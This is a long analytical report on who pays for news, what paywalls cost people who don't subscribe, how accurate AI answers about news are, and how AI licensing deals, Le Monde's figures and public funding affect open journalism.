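The age gap is not universal. In Denmark, 26% of people aged 18 to 24 pay, compared with 20% of all adults, according to Nordmedia Network's *Young Danes Are Now the Most Willing to Pay for News* (2026). Paying for news also doesn't always mean wanting more of it. The University of Navarra (2026) found that 14% of Spaniards who deliberately avoid the news pay for it, compared with 7% of those who don't avoid it. The university suggests that some people pay so they can stick to a few sources they find reliable or less overwhelming.

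In the Reuters Institute's survey, 81% of people who pay for news gave a personal benefit as at least part of their reason, most commonly useful content they could not get any other way. Almost half also mentioned values, such as supporting journalism because society needs it. If payers are right that they can't get this content elsewhere, people who don't pay go without it.

### Too expensive, or not wanted

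Pew also asked the 83% of Americans who had not paid for news to give their main reason. Of these, 49% said they could find plenty of free news, 32% were not interested enough, 10% found it too expensive and 8% thought it wasn't good enough to pay for. These groups make up about 41%, 27%, 8% and 7% of all American adults.

Only about one adult in twelve names price as the main obstacle. That probably understates how much price matters, because people could give only one main reason. Someone who says that free news is plentiful may also mean that a newspaper isn't worth another $10 a month. Ang and colleagues found firmer evidence in the browsing records of American households. After a local newspaper introduced a paywall, the share of its online readership from households earning less than $25,000 a year fell by three percentage points, or nearly a fifth.

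Yet most people did not read these newspapers even when they were free. In the same records, which run from 2006 to 2020, fewer than 15% of users spent at least ten minutes a year on their local newspaper's site.

A discount or a free account could help people who want the news and can't afford it. It wouldn't help the 27% who aren't interested, and this group may be growing. The Reuters Institute classes a quarter of the people it surveys as casual users, up from 16% in 2021. Casual users typically look at news once a week and have little or no interest in it. Reporting will reach them only if it appears in something they already watch or read.

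The 41% who rely on free news don't need help today. But they depend on it staying good, so they have the most to lose if the earlier steps of the argument turn out to be right.

Appeals to duty are unlikely to persuade many people who do not pay for news to subscribe. In Pew Research Center's *Few say Americans have a responsibility to pay for news*, a survey from December 2025, only 8% of Americans said individuals have a responsibility to pay. About 71% believed that news organisations were doing at least somewhat well financially, and the most common view was that these organisations should make most of their money from advertising.

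### What is free

Public broadcasters are the strongest counterexample to the fifth step. Ofcom, the British media regulator, found in 2026 that the BBC still dominates news in the UK, according to *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026). *DNR 2026* (2026), a summary of the Digital News Report for British publishers, puts trust in the BBC at 59%, and in ITV and Channel 4, which are also free to watch, at 57%. Only 30% of people in Britain trust news in general.

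Good free news doesn't seem to stop people from paying for news. British people who pay use the BBC more than the average person does. In Ireland, where 22% of people pay, the BBC and the Irish public broadcaster RTÉ are both among the five most used online news sources.

Other countries have weaker public broadcasters, or ones that much of the public dislikes. Across 26 countries, 37% of people told the Reuters Institute that public service news has a positive effect on national life, and 22% said it has a negative one. In five of those countries, including France and Slovakia, critics outnumbered supporters. The broadcasters in all five had been through some mix of upheaval, budget cuts and political pressure. The survey measured opinions of the broadcasters rather than their accuracy, but those opinions matter because a free source only helps people who are willing to use it.

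Some newspapers, such as the Salt Lake Tribune, are also free to read, and others, such as the Manchester Evening News, charge for only some articles. News agencies sell the same report to many sites, so a report that one site charges for is often free on another.

Social media and video networks are now the main source of news for 30% of people in the Reuters Institute's survey, up from 22% five years ago. The share of people who get news only from these networks has risen from 6% to 12% since 2020. The institute thinks many of them are in effect withdrawing from news and relying on what they happen to see while doing something else.

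People who do not pay may still see reliable news on social networks, because established newsrooms post there too. Individual creators who focus on news reach 27% of people each week, but only 3% say creators meet all their news needs. But a feed does not guarantee quality. One person could see a BBC report on TikTok while another sees a fabricated one.

### When free local news disappears

In a survey by Tomasik and Lipka, 53% of Americans said that when they reach a paywall, they first look for the information elsewhere. A third said they give up, and 1% said they pay. Looking elsewhere works well for a story that 20 publishers have covered, but browsing records suggest that for local news it seldom works, or that people seldom try.

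Ang and colleagues identified the five sites that competed most closely with each local newspaper in search results, many of them local television, radio or council sites. People who faced a new paywall spent more time on national newspapers, most of which also had paywalls, but not on the competing sites.

After local news paywalls went up, Americans' views of their local economy became less accurate, while their views of the national economy hardly changed. The loss of accuracy was concentrated in households earning less than $24,000 a year. Ang and colleagues found this by comparing actual economic growth in each county and in the country with answers to surveys by the polling company Gallup. From 2008 to 2017, Gallup asked Americans whether local businesses were hiring or laying off workers, and whether the national economy was getting better or worse.

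People in these households also felt safer, presumably because they saw less crime reporting. They may have become less aware of real danger, or they may have been spared coverage that exaggerated it. The study did not compare people's fears with crime rates, so its results are consistent with either explanation.

Streyczek found a similar pattern in political knowledge, using a survey that asks Americans which party controls each legislature and which party their representatives belong to. In the counties most exposed to paywalls, the share of correct answers fell by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points, from 74.5%. This small decline occurred entirely among people whose income, education and other characteristics made them unlikely to subscribe.

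Newspapers may also have changed what they published. A University of Michigan study found that they cut local coverage by 5.1% on average after introducing paywalls, which the researchers interpreted as a shift towards stories with wider appeal. Martin and colleagues' model predicts the opposite for a newspaper seeking subscribers. But reduced local coverage can't be the main reason for the loss of knowledge, because it would have affected subscribers as well.

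These studies are the best evidence for the fifth step. They probably understate the effect of a strict paywall, because most of the paywalls they studied were metered and still let people read some articles without paying. However, the studies end before people could ask a chatbot about a council meeting.

### Are the lies free?

Current Affairs' *The Truth Is Paywalled But The Lies Are Free* (August 2020) gave the argument its best-known slogan. The essay named respected publications with paywalls, including the New York Times, the New Yorker and the Financial Times. These examples can't establish that reliable outlets charge more often than unreliable ones, since one could also list reliable outlets that are free.

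The best count from around that time gave little support to the slogan. In 2019 the Reuters Institute examined 212 leading news organisations in seven countries. According to Seale's summary, only 3% had hard paywalls, while every broadcaster and 94% of outlets that had started online were free. But the study sorted outlets by type, not reliability, and a sample of leading news organisations would contain few sites that specialise in falsehoods.

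The 2019 sample is also out of date. CNN has since introduced a paywall, so broadcasters are no longer reliably free, and nearly all Americans now have a main local newspaper that charges. The first half of the slogan is therefore truer of American newspapers now than it was of the outlets in that sample, though it is still false of the BBC.

A more recent study, *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), does sort sites by reliability, but it examines whether they block AI crawlers, not whether they charge readers. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler entirely, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Across six snapshots from September 2023 to May 2025, reputable sites added more rules while misinformation sites changed little.

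These numbers do not measure what people can read without paying. A broadcaster that is free to the public can still block AI, and a newspaper with a paywall can license its articles to chatbots, as Le Monde does. A direct test would take a large sample of sites with independent reliability ratings and record how many articles a new visitor could open on each. It should also weight each site by its audience, because even a large number of unreliable free sites would do little harm if few people read them.

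The crawler study raises a different concern. If people who don't pay increasingly get their news from AI, and reliable sites are the ones blocking AI crawlers, AI answers could draw on worse material than the web as a whole offers.

### The case for AI answers

AI could also make people who don't pay better informed than they have ever been. Someone in Warsaw who has heard about a Norwegian oil scandal could ask for the main findings in Polish, in words a 14-year-old would understand, and then ask what a licensing round is. No newspaper subscription offers that. If the answers are like those in the Canadian audit, they will often include some of the substance of paywalled articles.

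*Will News Find Them With Generative AI?* examines whether news from generative AI is reaching people who usually follow little news. The study started from the expectation that tailored answers, a conversational style and the convenience of a tool people already use for other things might attract them. It also identified an obstacle, because people have to think of a question first, which television and social media feeds don't require.

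In a survey of 1,461 people in Germany just before the European elections of June 2024, few used AI for political information. Those who did tended to be more interested in politics, to trust the news more and to already use more news sources. The survey is more than two years old, but the 2026 Digital News Report also found that people who use chatbots for news are unusually interested in news.

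Differences in chatbot use by age give the optimistic case some support. Richard Fletcher, who co-wrote the Digital News Report, says in the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026) that people aged 18 to 24 are three times as likely as those over 55 to use chatbots for news. Young adults in many countries seldom pay for news, so AI is probably reaching some people who would not have subscribed. For now, though, most of them would have found the news elsewhere.

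### How accurate the answers are

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to run one of the largest tests of AI answers about news, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says* reports on a study that found at least one significant problem in 45% of AI assistants' answers about news. In 31% the sourcing was seriously flawed, and 20% contained invented details or outdated information. Pew Research Center's *New research shows AI assistants often misrepresent news content* adds that 81% had a problem of some kind.

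For someone who only wants to know what happened, the 20% figure matters more than the 45%, because an answer can be correct and still cite the wrong page. Gemini did much worse than the other assistants, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

The broadcasters who judged the answers compete with AI for audiences and want governments to regulate it, so they had some reason to be strict. The models they tested are also more than a year old, which makes the 45% figure a poor guide to current ones. The EBU was still citing the figure in July 2026, in a statement reported by Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

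Later tests give a more mixed picture. In August 2026 the American public radio network NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots and four search engines with 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a thousand-year-old monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot caught that falsehood (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots mostly debunked the false stories and did better than the search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*).

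The test result is good for people who choose to ask a chatbot but bad for the much larger number who see a summary because they searched for something. However, the test was small and covered only one kind of falsehood, well-known propaganda, which may be easier to catch than an ordinary mistake about a local election.

Chatbots still have difficulty with facts that change. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested five leading models over ten weeks for its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. It found persistent failures on time-sensitive facts about public life, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*. Counting errors misses other faults. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes chatbots that got the facts right but failed on context and judgement, in ways that subtly lent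 support to conspiracy theories.

Xu and colleagues provide the most detailed figures for AI Overviews. They split the overviews they collected in March and April 2026 into 98,020 claims and checked each against the pages it cited. The cited pages contradicted 4.1% of the claims and did not address another 7.0%, at least in the text the researchers could retrieve. Checking a claim against its cited page doesn't establish whether the claim is true, because the page may be wrong or incomplete.

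The 4.1% figure is a share of claims, so it can't be compared directly with the EBU's 45%, which is a share of whole answers. The overviews contained about 13 claims each. If each claim had a 4.1% chance of contradicting its source, independently of the others, about 42% of overviews would contain at least one contradiction (1 − 0.959¹³). The true share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in the same answers. Even so, someone who reads several overviews a day will regularly see a claim that contradicts its source.

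Whether these answers leave someone worse informed depends on what they would have read instead. People who stop opening the BBC's site and read overviews are probably worse off, but those who would otherwise have seen only a rumour on Facebook, or nothing, may well be better off.

### Which newsrooms the answers rely on

*AI's got news for you* (2026), a report by the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, examined how ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and AI Overviews answered questions about the news. The most-cited outlet accounted for 34% of the journalistic sources in the answers. The BBC, Britain's dominant free news source, did not appear in any of ChatGPT's or Gemini's answers.

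The outlet that chatbots cite most will pass on its blind spots and mistakes to many people who never chose to read it, even if it is excellent. The sources a chatbot uses can also change overnight, so readers can't get to know them as they would a newspaper. IPPR found that AI tools pay for and favour some outlets, use others for free and leave out those that block them. People who rely on a chatbot therefore won't see reporting from a free newsroom that blocks AI, even though they could read it on the newsroom's own site.

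So far this doesn't seem to have filled AI Overviews with unreliable sources. Xu and colleagues found that the sites AI Overviews cited were more credible than those on the first page of ordinary results for the same search. An earlier study found the opposite, but it sorted sites into broad categories, whereas Xu and colleagues scored each site individually. Google may also have an advantage over other AI companies, because few publishers can do without a place in its search results.

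However, the researchers found that how accurately an overview reported a source was largely independent of the source's quality. Google can misreport a claim that a careful newsroom has checked, and people who read the overview may never see the correction that the newsroom would normally publish on its own site.

### Benefits for people who never see the story

Reporting can help people who don't pay for it, read it or ask a chatbot about it, as the Washington Post's series on police shootings did. A story needs only a few readers to have this effect, provided one of them can act on it. A paywall hardly matters here, since a police chief or a regulator can afford a subscription.

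Officials may also behave better because they expect a reporter to discover any misconduct. This benefit is hard to see, since an official who decides not to rig a contract leaves no scandal to report. The effect depends on the newsroom having a reporter to send and on officials believing that exposure would hurt them.

Exposure hurts a politician most if voters hear about it, so the number of readers matters. Suppose a mayor leads by three percentage points and one in ten voters who read an investigation would switch to the challenger. If 20% of voters read it, 2% switch. Each switch takes a vote from the mayor and gives it to the challenger, so the lead shrinks by four points and the mayor loses. If a paywall halves the readership, the lead shrinks by only two points and the mayor wins. The challenger could prevent that by quoting the investigation in every speech, which is another way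 news gets past a paywall.

There is good evidence that news coverage affects what governments do, and Streyczek cites several of the best-known studies. Besley and Burgess (2002) found that Indian state governments responded more to crop failures and floods where more people read newspapers. Ferraz and Finan (2008) found that when Brazil's government audited randomly chosen towns for corruption, voters punished corrupt mayors more where a local radio station could broadcast the findings. Snyder and Strömberg (2010) found that members of the US Congress who got less local newspaper coverage did less for their districts, which also received less federal money.

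These studies did not examine paywalls, which leave the coverage in place but reduce how many people see it. The two paywall studies measured voting but not corruption or spending. Streyczek found that turnout fell by about 2% among people unlikely to subscribe, mainly in elections to Congress and state legislatures. The result is only suggestive, because it excludes strongly partisan counties, and the fall across the whole sample was too small to distinguish from chance.

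Ang and colleagues found that turnout rose in presidential elections, probably because people were reading more national news. In midterm elections, when there is no presidential race, turnout did not change overall but fell in the poorest quarter of counties. Both studies suggest that poorer people took less part in the elections that depend most on local coverage.

For people who don't pay, a newspaper with a paywall is still much better than no newspaper. Developers know that its reporter can attend planning meetings, which helps protect residents. But if newspapers publish 5% less local news after they start charging, as the University of Michigan study found, some meetings will have no reporter, and residents will lose that protection whether they subscribe or not.

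## Who else could pay for open news?

A town whose residents won't pay for a newspaper could still have a reporter at its planning meetings if somebody else paid the salary. The fifth step of the argument would then fail, because people who don't subscribe would still have reliable news. AI companies are obvious candidates, since they use the reporting and can afford to pay for it, but so far they have given a few large publishers useful sums and most small ones little or nothing. Governments and donors have paid for news for much longer. Public money has kept a good deal of news free, at some risk to its independence.

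### Flat fees, crawls and answers

Most of the large payments so far have come through licensing deals, in which an AI company pays a publisher to use its articles. Le Monde's 2024 deal with OpenAI covers both training and answers in ChatGPT, while its 2025 deal with the AI search company Perplexity covers answers but not training, according to Brooker. A fixed fee is easy to budget for, but it doesn't rise if the AI company uses the articles more than expected, and the company may not renew the deal. One executive told Digiday that publishers should assume they will never get such a payment again, and some publishers now want a flat fee plus a further payment based on use.

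Many contracts with small websites would be worth less than the cost of negotiating them. Pay per crawl avoids the negotiation by letting a publisher set a price that a crawler's operator must pay to get a page. TollBit, one of the first companies to offer this, says that more than 7,000 publisher sites have installed its technology, as Pachal reports. Cloudflare launched its own version in 2025.

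A crawl turned out to be a poor measure of value. In *Making AI search smarter*, Cloudflare's account of its change of plan, Conroy points out that an AI company might crawl one page once and cite it in thousands of answers, but crawl another repeatedly and never use it. At 1 cent a crawl, a page crawled 100 times and never used earns $1, while a page crawled once and used in 10,000 answers earns 1 cent. Cloudflare also estimates that more than half of crawls by well-behaved bots are of pages that haven't changed.

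In July 2026 Cloudflare began replacing Pay Per Crawl with Pay Per Use, which charges AI companies for using content rather than for crawling it (The Next Web, 2026). One partner, the AI search company Ceramic.ai, pays publishers when their pages appear in its results. You.com, another AI search company, lets AI agents buy individual articles when they need them. Cloudflare calls the system an experiment. Neither partner has nearly the reach of Google or OpenAI, so the income is probably small for now.

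Charging by use also fails to pay publishers for some of the value they provide. Pachal cites a study of more than 548,000 pages in which only about 15% of what ChatGPT retrieved appeared in its final answers. On average, a publisher would have to charge nearly seven times as much per use as per retrieval to earn the same money. A page that ChatGPT doesn't cite may still have shaped the answer. Another study found that ChatGPT relies heavily on Reddit for background on a topic but rarely credits it.

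A web page brings in little money, whether a person views it or an AI system fetches it. Exa, one of the brokers that crawl the web and sell access to what they collect, charges AI developers $1 for the full text of 1,000 pages. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that 1,000 page views by people earn a publisher roughly $9 to $31 in advertising. At Exa's price, Mother Jones would have needed 350 million fetches to recover the $350,000 it spent on its prison investigation, even if the broker passed on everything it charged.

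### What Google and Microsoft offer

Google's "AI contribution pilot" pays some publishers when their material "significantly" contributes to an answer in Gemini, AI Overviews or AI Mode (Davies and Guaglione, 2026, *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*). Participating publishers see a monthly earnings figure but no explanation of how Google calculated it, and they can leave at any time. Critics told Davies and Guaglione that the programme looked more like legal cover than a serious payment.

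About 100 publishers are taking part in Google's test of payments for AI Overviews, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*. One is on course to earn more than $1 million a year, another has received between $50,000 and $60,000, and some smaller sites have earned less than $1,000 over several months (figures collected in Abu-Fadel (2026), *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely*). Several small and midsize publishers said the payments came to about 0.1% of their advertising revenue.

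For a site with $5 million a year in advertising revenue, that is $5,000. If half of its visits come from search and AI Overviews remove 5% to 15% of those, the site loses $125,000 to $375,000. The payment would cover about 1.3% to 4% of that loss. Sites on subjects with keen readers and little competing coverage, such as anime and gaming, tend to earn more, so a newspaper covering the same election as its competitors would probably earn less.

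Google has a separate arrangement with larger news publishers, including Der Spiegel, El País and The Guardian. MediaPost's *Google Pays News Publishers For Content, Expands AI Pilot* (2026) reported that Google was expanding its paid news pilot in October. Press Gazette notes that Google avoids the word "licensing" and pays for "extended display rights" and for delivery of articles through direct data feeds. The wording matters because Google does not want to concede that every use of journalism requires payment. It told British lawmakers that it would pay for access to journalism but not for training on it, and it would not define AI Overviews as a use it should pay for, according to Digiday's *The Rundown*.

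Microsoft announced a marketplace in February 2026 in which publishers set their terms and AI companies choose what to license. It designed the system with the Associated Press, Condé Nast, People Inc. and others, and signed up Yahoo as an early buyer. In *Building Toward a Sustainable Content Economy for the Agentic Web* (2026), Microsoft promises to include publishers of all sizes and to pay them for "delivered value". It does not explain how to measure that value, which is hard when dozens of publishers have published the same fact.

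### Who is owed the money for a fact?

*Paying for Information, Not for Clicks*, an October 2026 proposal that several Microsoft employees helped write, describes a way to trace AI answers back to publishers. Software breaks every article into "blocks", each a single fact or piece of commentary. It merges blocks that mean the same thing and records which publishers carried each one, and when. An AI system then writes its answer from the blocks and cites the ones it used, so the record shows which publishers might have a claim to payment.

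The researchers tried this on 1,974 search queries about the war between the United States and Iran, all from a single hour in June 2026. The average of 22.4 publishers combines facts and commentary. Each cited fact appeared at an average of 35.1 publishers, and each cited piece of commentary at 5.6.

Suppose an answer uses two facts. Newsroom A broke the first and site B repeated it. Only newsroom C has the second. The proposal compares three ways of dividing the payment.

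| Payment rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split each fact equally | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Pay whoever published first | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Pay whoever completes the answer | 17% | 17% | 67% |

Under the last rule, an incomplete answer is worth nothing. The publishers join one at a time in a random order, and the one that supplies the final missing fact gets the whole payment. C does that in four of the six possible orders, and A and B in one each. Economists call this kind of average a Shapley value, which is what each member adds to a group, averaged over every order in which the members could have joined.

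All three rules come from one model of a reader who reads the publishers one at a time. Once the reader has found a share *x* of the facts in the answer, their satisfaction is *x*^α, and each publisher earns according to how much satisfaction it adds. With α = 1, every new fact is worth the same, so a random reading order gives the equal split and reading in order of publication gives the first-to-publish rule. A higher α makes a partial answer worth less. At α = 2, C would get 58%, and as α rises further, its share approaches the 67% in the table.

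Under an equal split, a newsroom that breaks a story earns less as more publishers copy it. If an AI company paid 1 cent for an answer containing ten facts, each fact would earn a tenth of a cent. To earn $1,000 from one fact, the newsroom that broke it would need that fact to appear in a million answers under the first-to-publish rule, or 35 million under an equal split among 35 publishers.

In the test, established newsrooms made up 10% of the publishers. They received 42% of the money under an equal split and between 46% and 50% when it went to whoever published first, so the choice made only a modest difference to them as a group. But one newsroom's share rose from 0.62% to 4.70% under the first-to-publish rule, because so many others had repeated its reporting. The same rule paid nothing to 34.6% of publishers, who would have little reason to join. A compromise might give half of the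 payment to the first publisher and split the other half equally among all of them. With 35 publishers, the first would get 51% and the rest about 1.4% each.

Rewarding the first publisher also requires knowing who published first. Only a third of the pages from established newsrooms carried an exact publication time, and many others had just a date, which the software treated as midnight. One specialised information site jumped from 95th place to 4th, probably for that reason. French outlets often follow a rival's story within four minutes, so a date is not precise enough. Even exact times wouldn't fully settle who deserves the reward, because an outlet that publishes second may have done its own reporting.

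A bigger problem for verified news is that none of the rules depends on whether a claim is true. A newsroom that spends an hour confirming a report could lose the whole payment to a site that published it unchecked. The researchers think this matters less than it seems because fabricated stories are a small part of what people read, but the rule would still reward publishing before checking.

An AI company would also have to compare everything publishers had released, not only the pages it retrieved for a given question. Among the retrieved pages alone, 86.2% of the cited blocks seemed to have a single publisher, so a site that had copied a fact could collect the payment for an exclusive. Keeping the larger record would also benefit the company, because removing duplicates cut the text its model had to process by 54%.

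The proposal divides a pot of money without estimating how big it should be. A town's only newspaper would do well under any of the three rules, since nobody else has its facts. But if AI systems used its reporting in 5,000 answers a month, and the paper earned the full cent for each, it would receive $50 a month.

### Le Monde's deals and its ratios

Le Monde is the strongest example in favor of signing with AI companies. It has agreements with OpenAI and Perplexity, and since December 2025 it has had one with Meta for use in Meta's AI assistant. Its chief executive, Dreyfus, told Brooker that he saw no drawbacks so far. He called the income "significant" but did not give the sum. Staff journalists share a quarter of it through a yearly bonus.

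In 2025, Le Monde's digital-only subscribers brought in €72 million, while its newsroom of 570 people cost about €81 million. Le Monde would need €12 million a year from AI companies to close that €9 million gap, because a quarter of the AI money would go to its journalists.

Dreyfus's figures for how much more readily ChatGPT's visitors subscribe have changed during the year.

| 2026 | ChatGPT compared with | Reported advantage |
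|---|---|---|
| April | Facebook | 20 times |
| April | Google Discover | 50 times |
| September | Facebook | 26 times |
| September | Google Discover | 260 times |
| November | Google search | 13 times |

The September figures come from an interview summarised in Search Engine Journal's *Le Monde Says AI Overviews Haven’t Hurt Its Audience So Far*, and again Dreyfus gave no underlying rates or visitor numbers. They are hard to reconcile with the April figures. In April, Facebook visitors must have subscribed at 2.5 times the rate of Discover visitors (50 ÷ 20), but by September it was 10 times (260 ÷ 26). Much of the jump from 50 to 260 therefore has nothing to do with ChatGPT. Either Discover visitors became much less likely to subscribe, or Le Monde measured something different.

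The November claim changed as news outlets repeated it. The Irish Times' *‘Easy scapegoat’ for news publishers to blame AI for low readership* (2026) said ChatGPT had boosted subscriber numbers 13 times more than Google searches had. The headline of Comunidade Cultura e Arte's *CEO do Le monde, Louis Dreyfus, afirma que tráfego encaminhado por IA* (2026), published in Portugal the same day, referred to 13 times as much traffic. If Dreyfus was again talking about the rate at which visitors subscribe, both versions are wrong.

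Suppose Google search sends Le Monde a million visitors, and 100 of them subscribe. An early 2025 report by TollBit, cited in the Tow Center's *Journalism Zero* (2025), found that AI search services sent about 96% less traffic to websites than Google did. On that basis, ChatGPT might send 43,000 visitors. If they subscribed at 13 times the rate of Google's visitors, Le Monde would gain 56 subscribers, a welcome addition but fewer than the 100 from Google. If ChatGPT instead produced 13 times as many subscribers as Google, Le Monde would gain 1,300.

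Some of those 56 might have subscribed without ChatGPT. A person who reads an extract in a chatbot and still wants the full article is already keen, much like the engaged readers who were about 100 times as likely to subscribe in the study by Martin and colleagues. A few years ago that person might have come from a search engine. To find out how many subscribers the deals added, Le Monde would have to estimate how many it would have had without them, perhaps by withholding some articles from ChatGPT at random. Le Monde is better placed than most publishers to try this because OpenAI gives it exclusive data on how its articles perform in ChatGPT, according to an executive in Journal du Net's *Justine Werbrouck (M Publicité)* (2026).

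Dreyfus also reported no sudden drop in Le Monde's audience about seven weeks after Google introduced AI Overviews in France in the summer of 2026, and 24,000 new subscribers in each of July and August. But he gave no separate figures for visits from search. Le Monde's apps, which AI Overviews barely affect, supplied 36% of the group's traffic in August, so a regional paper without a popular app can't expect the same results.

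### Publishers without an offer

Large deals may be getting harder to find. Pachal quotes a publishing executive who said talks with AI companies had all but stopped, and a consultant who considers the market for deals with model makers effectively closed. But Cloudflare counted more than 50 major agreements over the past year, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Both may be right, because a full-year count may not show a slowdown in the last few months. Still, the views of one executive and one consultant are weak evidence that the market has closed.

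Dreyfus worries that too few French publishers have signed. He wants competitors that can afford to hire journalists, and said that Le Monde would have "a market issue" if it were the only publisher still growing.

Sulzberger, of the New York Times, argues for resistance. He accepts licensing in principle, and the Times has signed deals of its own, but he objects that AI companies negotiate after they have already taken the articles and intend to keep using them whatever the publisher decides. Many smaller newsrooms whose work they have used have received no offer. He estimates that less than 0.5% of private AI investment in the United States goes to the people and companies whose work the models depend on. That investment was nearly $350 billion in 2025, so news, books, music and everything else would together receive at most about $1.75 billion, less than the Times alone spent on its journalism.

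He urges publishers to defend their rights in court, although he admits that few can. The Times' own case had lasted two and a half years by June 2026 and cost more than $20 million. A victory would help every publisher, including those that contributed nothing, so each has a reason to wait for somebody else to sue. If the more than 2,000 members of the News/Media Alliance, an American trade body, had split the bill, each would have paid about $10,000.

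A publisher that refuses every deal with AI companies gets neither the money nor the links. Le Monde's experience suggests that a famous newspaper can do well by signing, but it is of very little use to a small newspaper that may never receive an offer.

### Does the money keep articles open?

Even generous licence fees would do little for people who don't subscribe if publishers earned them by putting articles behind paywalls. After machine summaries had cut both its visits and its potential subscribers by 30%, the example site from earlier would earn $14,000 a month by staying free and $12,600 with a paywall. If an AI company paid it $1,000 a month either way, the site would still earn more by staying free. But if the company paid $2,000 a month, and only for articles it couldn't get for free, the site would earn $14,600 with a paywall and would put one up.

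AI companies have a reason to pay for what they can't otherwise get. Google says it pays for access, and Microsoft presents its marketplace partly as a way to reach authoritative material behind paywalls. A publisher can respond by blocking crawlers while leaving its pages open to people. Blocking works less well for facts that many free sites have repeated, so the fees will tend to favour exclusive, hard-to-copy reporting, which is also the kind that sells subscriptions.

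Payment for each use is, in principle, better for open news, because an article can contribute to an answer whether or not it has a paywall. Google's pilot seems to work this way, but its payments amount to 0.1% of advertising revenue, which is too little to persuade publishers to remove their paywalls.

Licensing can also fund journalism without making it free to read. Le Monde has licensing income, but its full articles stay behind the paywall. An AI company or a government could pay on the condition that the public gets free access, but a publisher would then want enough money to replace its subscription revenue. For Le Monde, that would be at least €72 million a year.

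### Standards, courts and regulators

How much publishers can charge AI companies depends partly on whether they can see what those companies use. The BBC, the Financial Times, the Guardian, the Telegraph and Sky News founded a coalition called SPUR in February 2026 to work on this. By October it had more than 80 members in over 20 countries, including the New York Times and The Economist. *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists many of them. SPUR does not negotiate licences for its members. Its first standard, launched in October, lets AI companies record each time they retrieve an article, use it in an answer, cite it or show it to someone, and send the record to the publisher. Le Monde could use such records to replace its ratios with counts, but the standard will only help if AI companies adopt it.

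Publishers can also change a company's behaviour by acting together. In October, Meta published new terms for business accounts. Legal experts said the terms would let it scrape websites connected to those accounts. Publishers feared they would have to either give their articles away or lose their audience on Facebook and Instagram. *Meta delays rollout of updated commercial terms amid publishers' collective pushback* (Guaglione, 2026) reports that Meta removed the word "train" from the terms, limited the stated use to advertising and business products, and postponed the start from 30 October to 20 November. Meta says the terms don't change how it crawls websites.

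Courts have not yet settled whether AI companies have to pay publishers for using their work, and publishers are still filing lawsuits. USA Today's owner sued OpenAI in October. The US Justice Department has taken OpenAI's side in one case, arguing that training on publishers' work can be fair use. If courts agree, publishers will mainly be able to sell what they can withhold, such as fast access to new articles. If courts disagree, AI companies will need permission to copy articles, and even small newspapers will be able to sell it.

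Competition law has moved faster in Britain. Publishers had complained that they could not keep their articles out of Google's AI Overviews without risking their place in its ordinary search results. The Competition and Markets Authority has now required Google to let them opt out without that risk, according to Abu-Fadel. The authority has been slower to act on payment. The think tank Interface criticised it in an April 2026 policy brief, *From Crisis to Renewal*, for delaying any requirement that Google negotiate fair terms with publishers.

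The right to opt out is worth most to a publisher with exclusive news. If one of 35 newspapers carrying a fact opts out, Google can write the same summary from the other 34, and the newspaper loses its link. All 35 might gain by opting out together, but each would then be tempted to opt back in and get the only links. A town's only newspaper doesn't have this problem, because Google can't write the summary without it.

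The European Union is considering both refusal and payment, but more slowly. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for AI, and Interface warns that complex cases can take up to five years. In March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a non-binding report calling for collective licensing and for compensation from AI companies that demonstrably divert publishers' traffic and revenue. In August APIG, an alliance of French publishers, asked France's competition authority to enforce commitments that Google made in 2022. APIG cited a regulator's estimate that AI Overviews had reduced traffic by 33% to 38% in other European markets, but it has since said that early reports from France show no massive effect.

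Forcing technology companies to pay can backfire. When Canada passed a law in 2023 to make platforms pay for news, Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram there. The Tow Center suggests that AI companies would find it harder to give up news, because their products need reliable, current information. That gives publishers as a group some leverage, but an AI company can do without almost any single publisher.

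### Public money

Governments can pay for reporting that benefits people who would never buy it. The main funding methods differ considerably in how much news they make free to read.

Public broadcasters provide the most open news. Households in Britain that watch live television or the BBC's streaming service pay a licence fee, which was £174.50 a year in 2025. The fee raises about £3.8 billion a year for all of the BBC's work, including drama and sport. Anyone can read the BBC's news site without a licence.

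A small part of that money also pays for the kind of reporting that people lose when local newspapers charge or close. Through the Local Democracy Reporting Service, the BBC spends around £8 million a year on about 165 reporters who work for local news organisations and cover councils. That is roughly £48,000 per reporter and 0.2% of licence fee income. Hundreds of outlets can use their stories, so a story behind one outlet's paywall can still be available at another.

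Tax credits for subscriptions do much less for people who don't pay. From 2020 to 2024, Canadians could claim 15% of the cost of qualifying digital news subscriptions, up to $75 a year. For a subscription costing $10 a month, the credit was worth $18 a year, and the subscriber still paid the other $102. People who owed no income tax got nothing. Much of the money presumably went to people who would have subscribed anyway, since only about one adult in twelve in Pew's American survey named price as the main reason for not paying.

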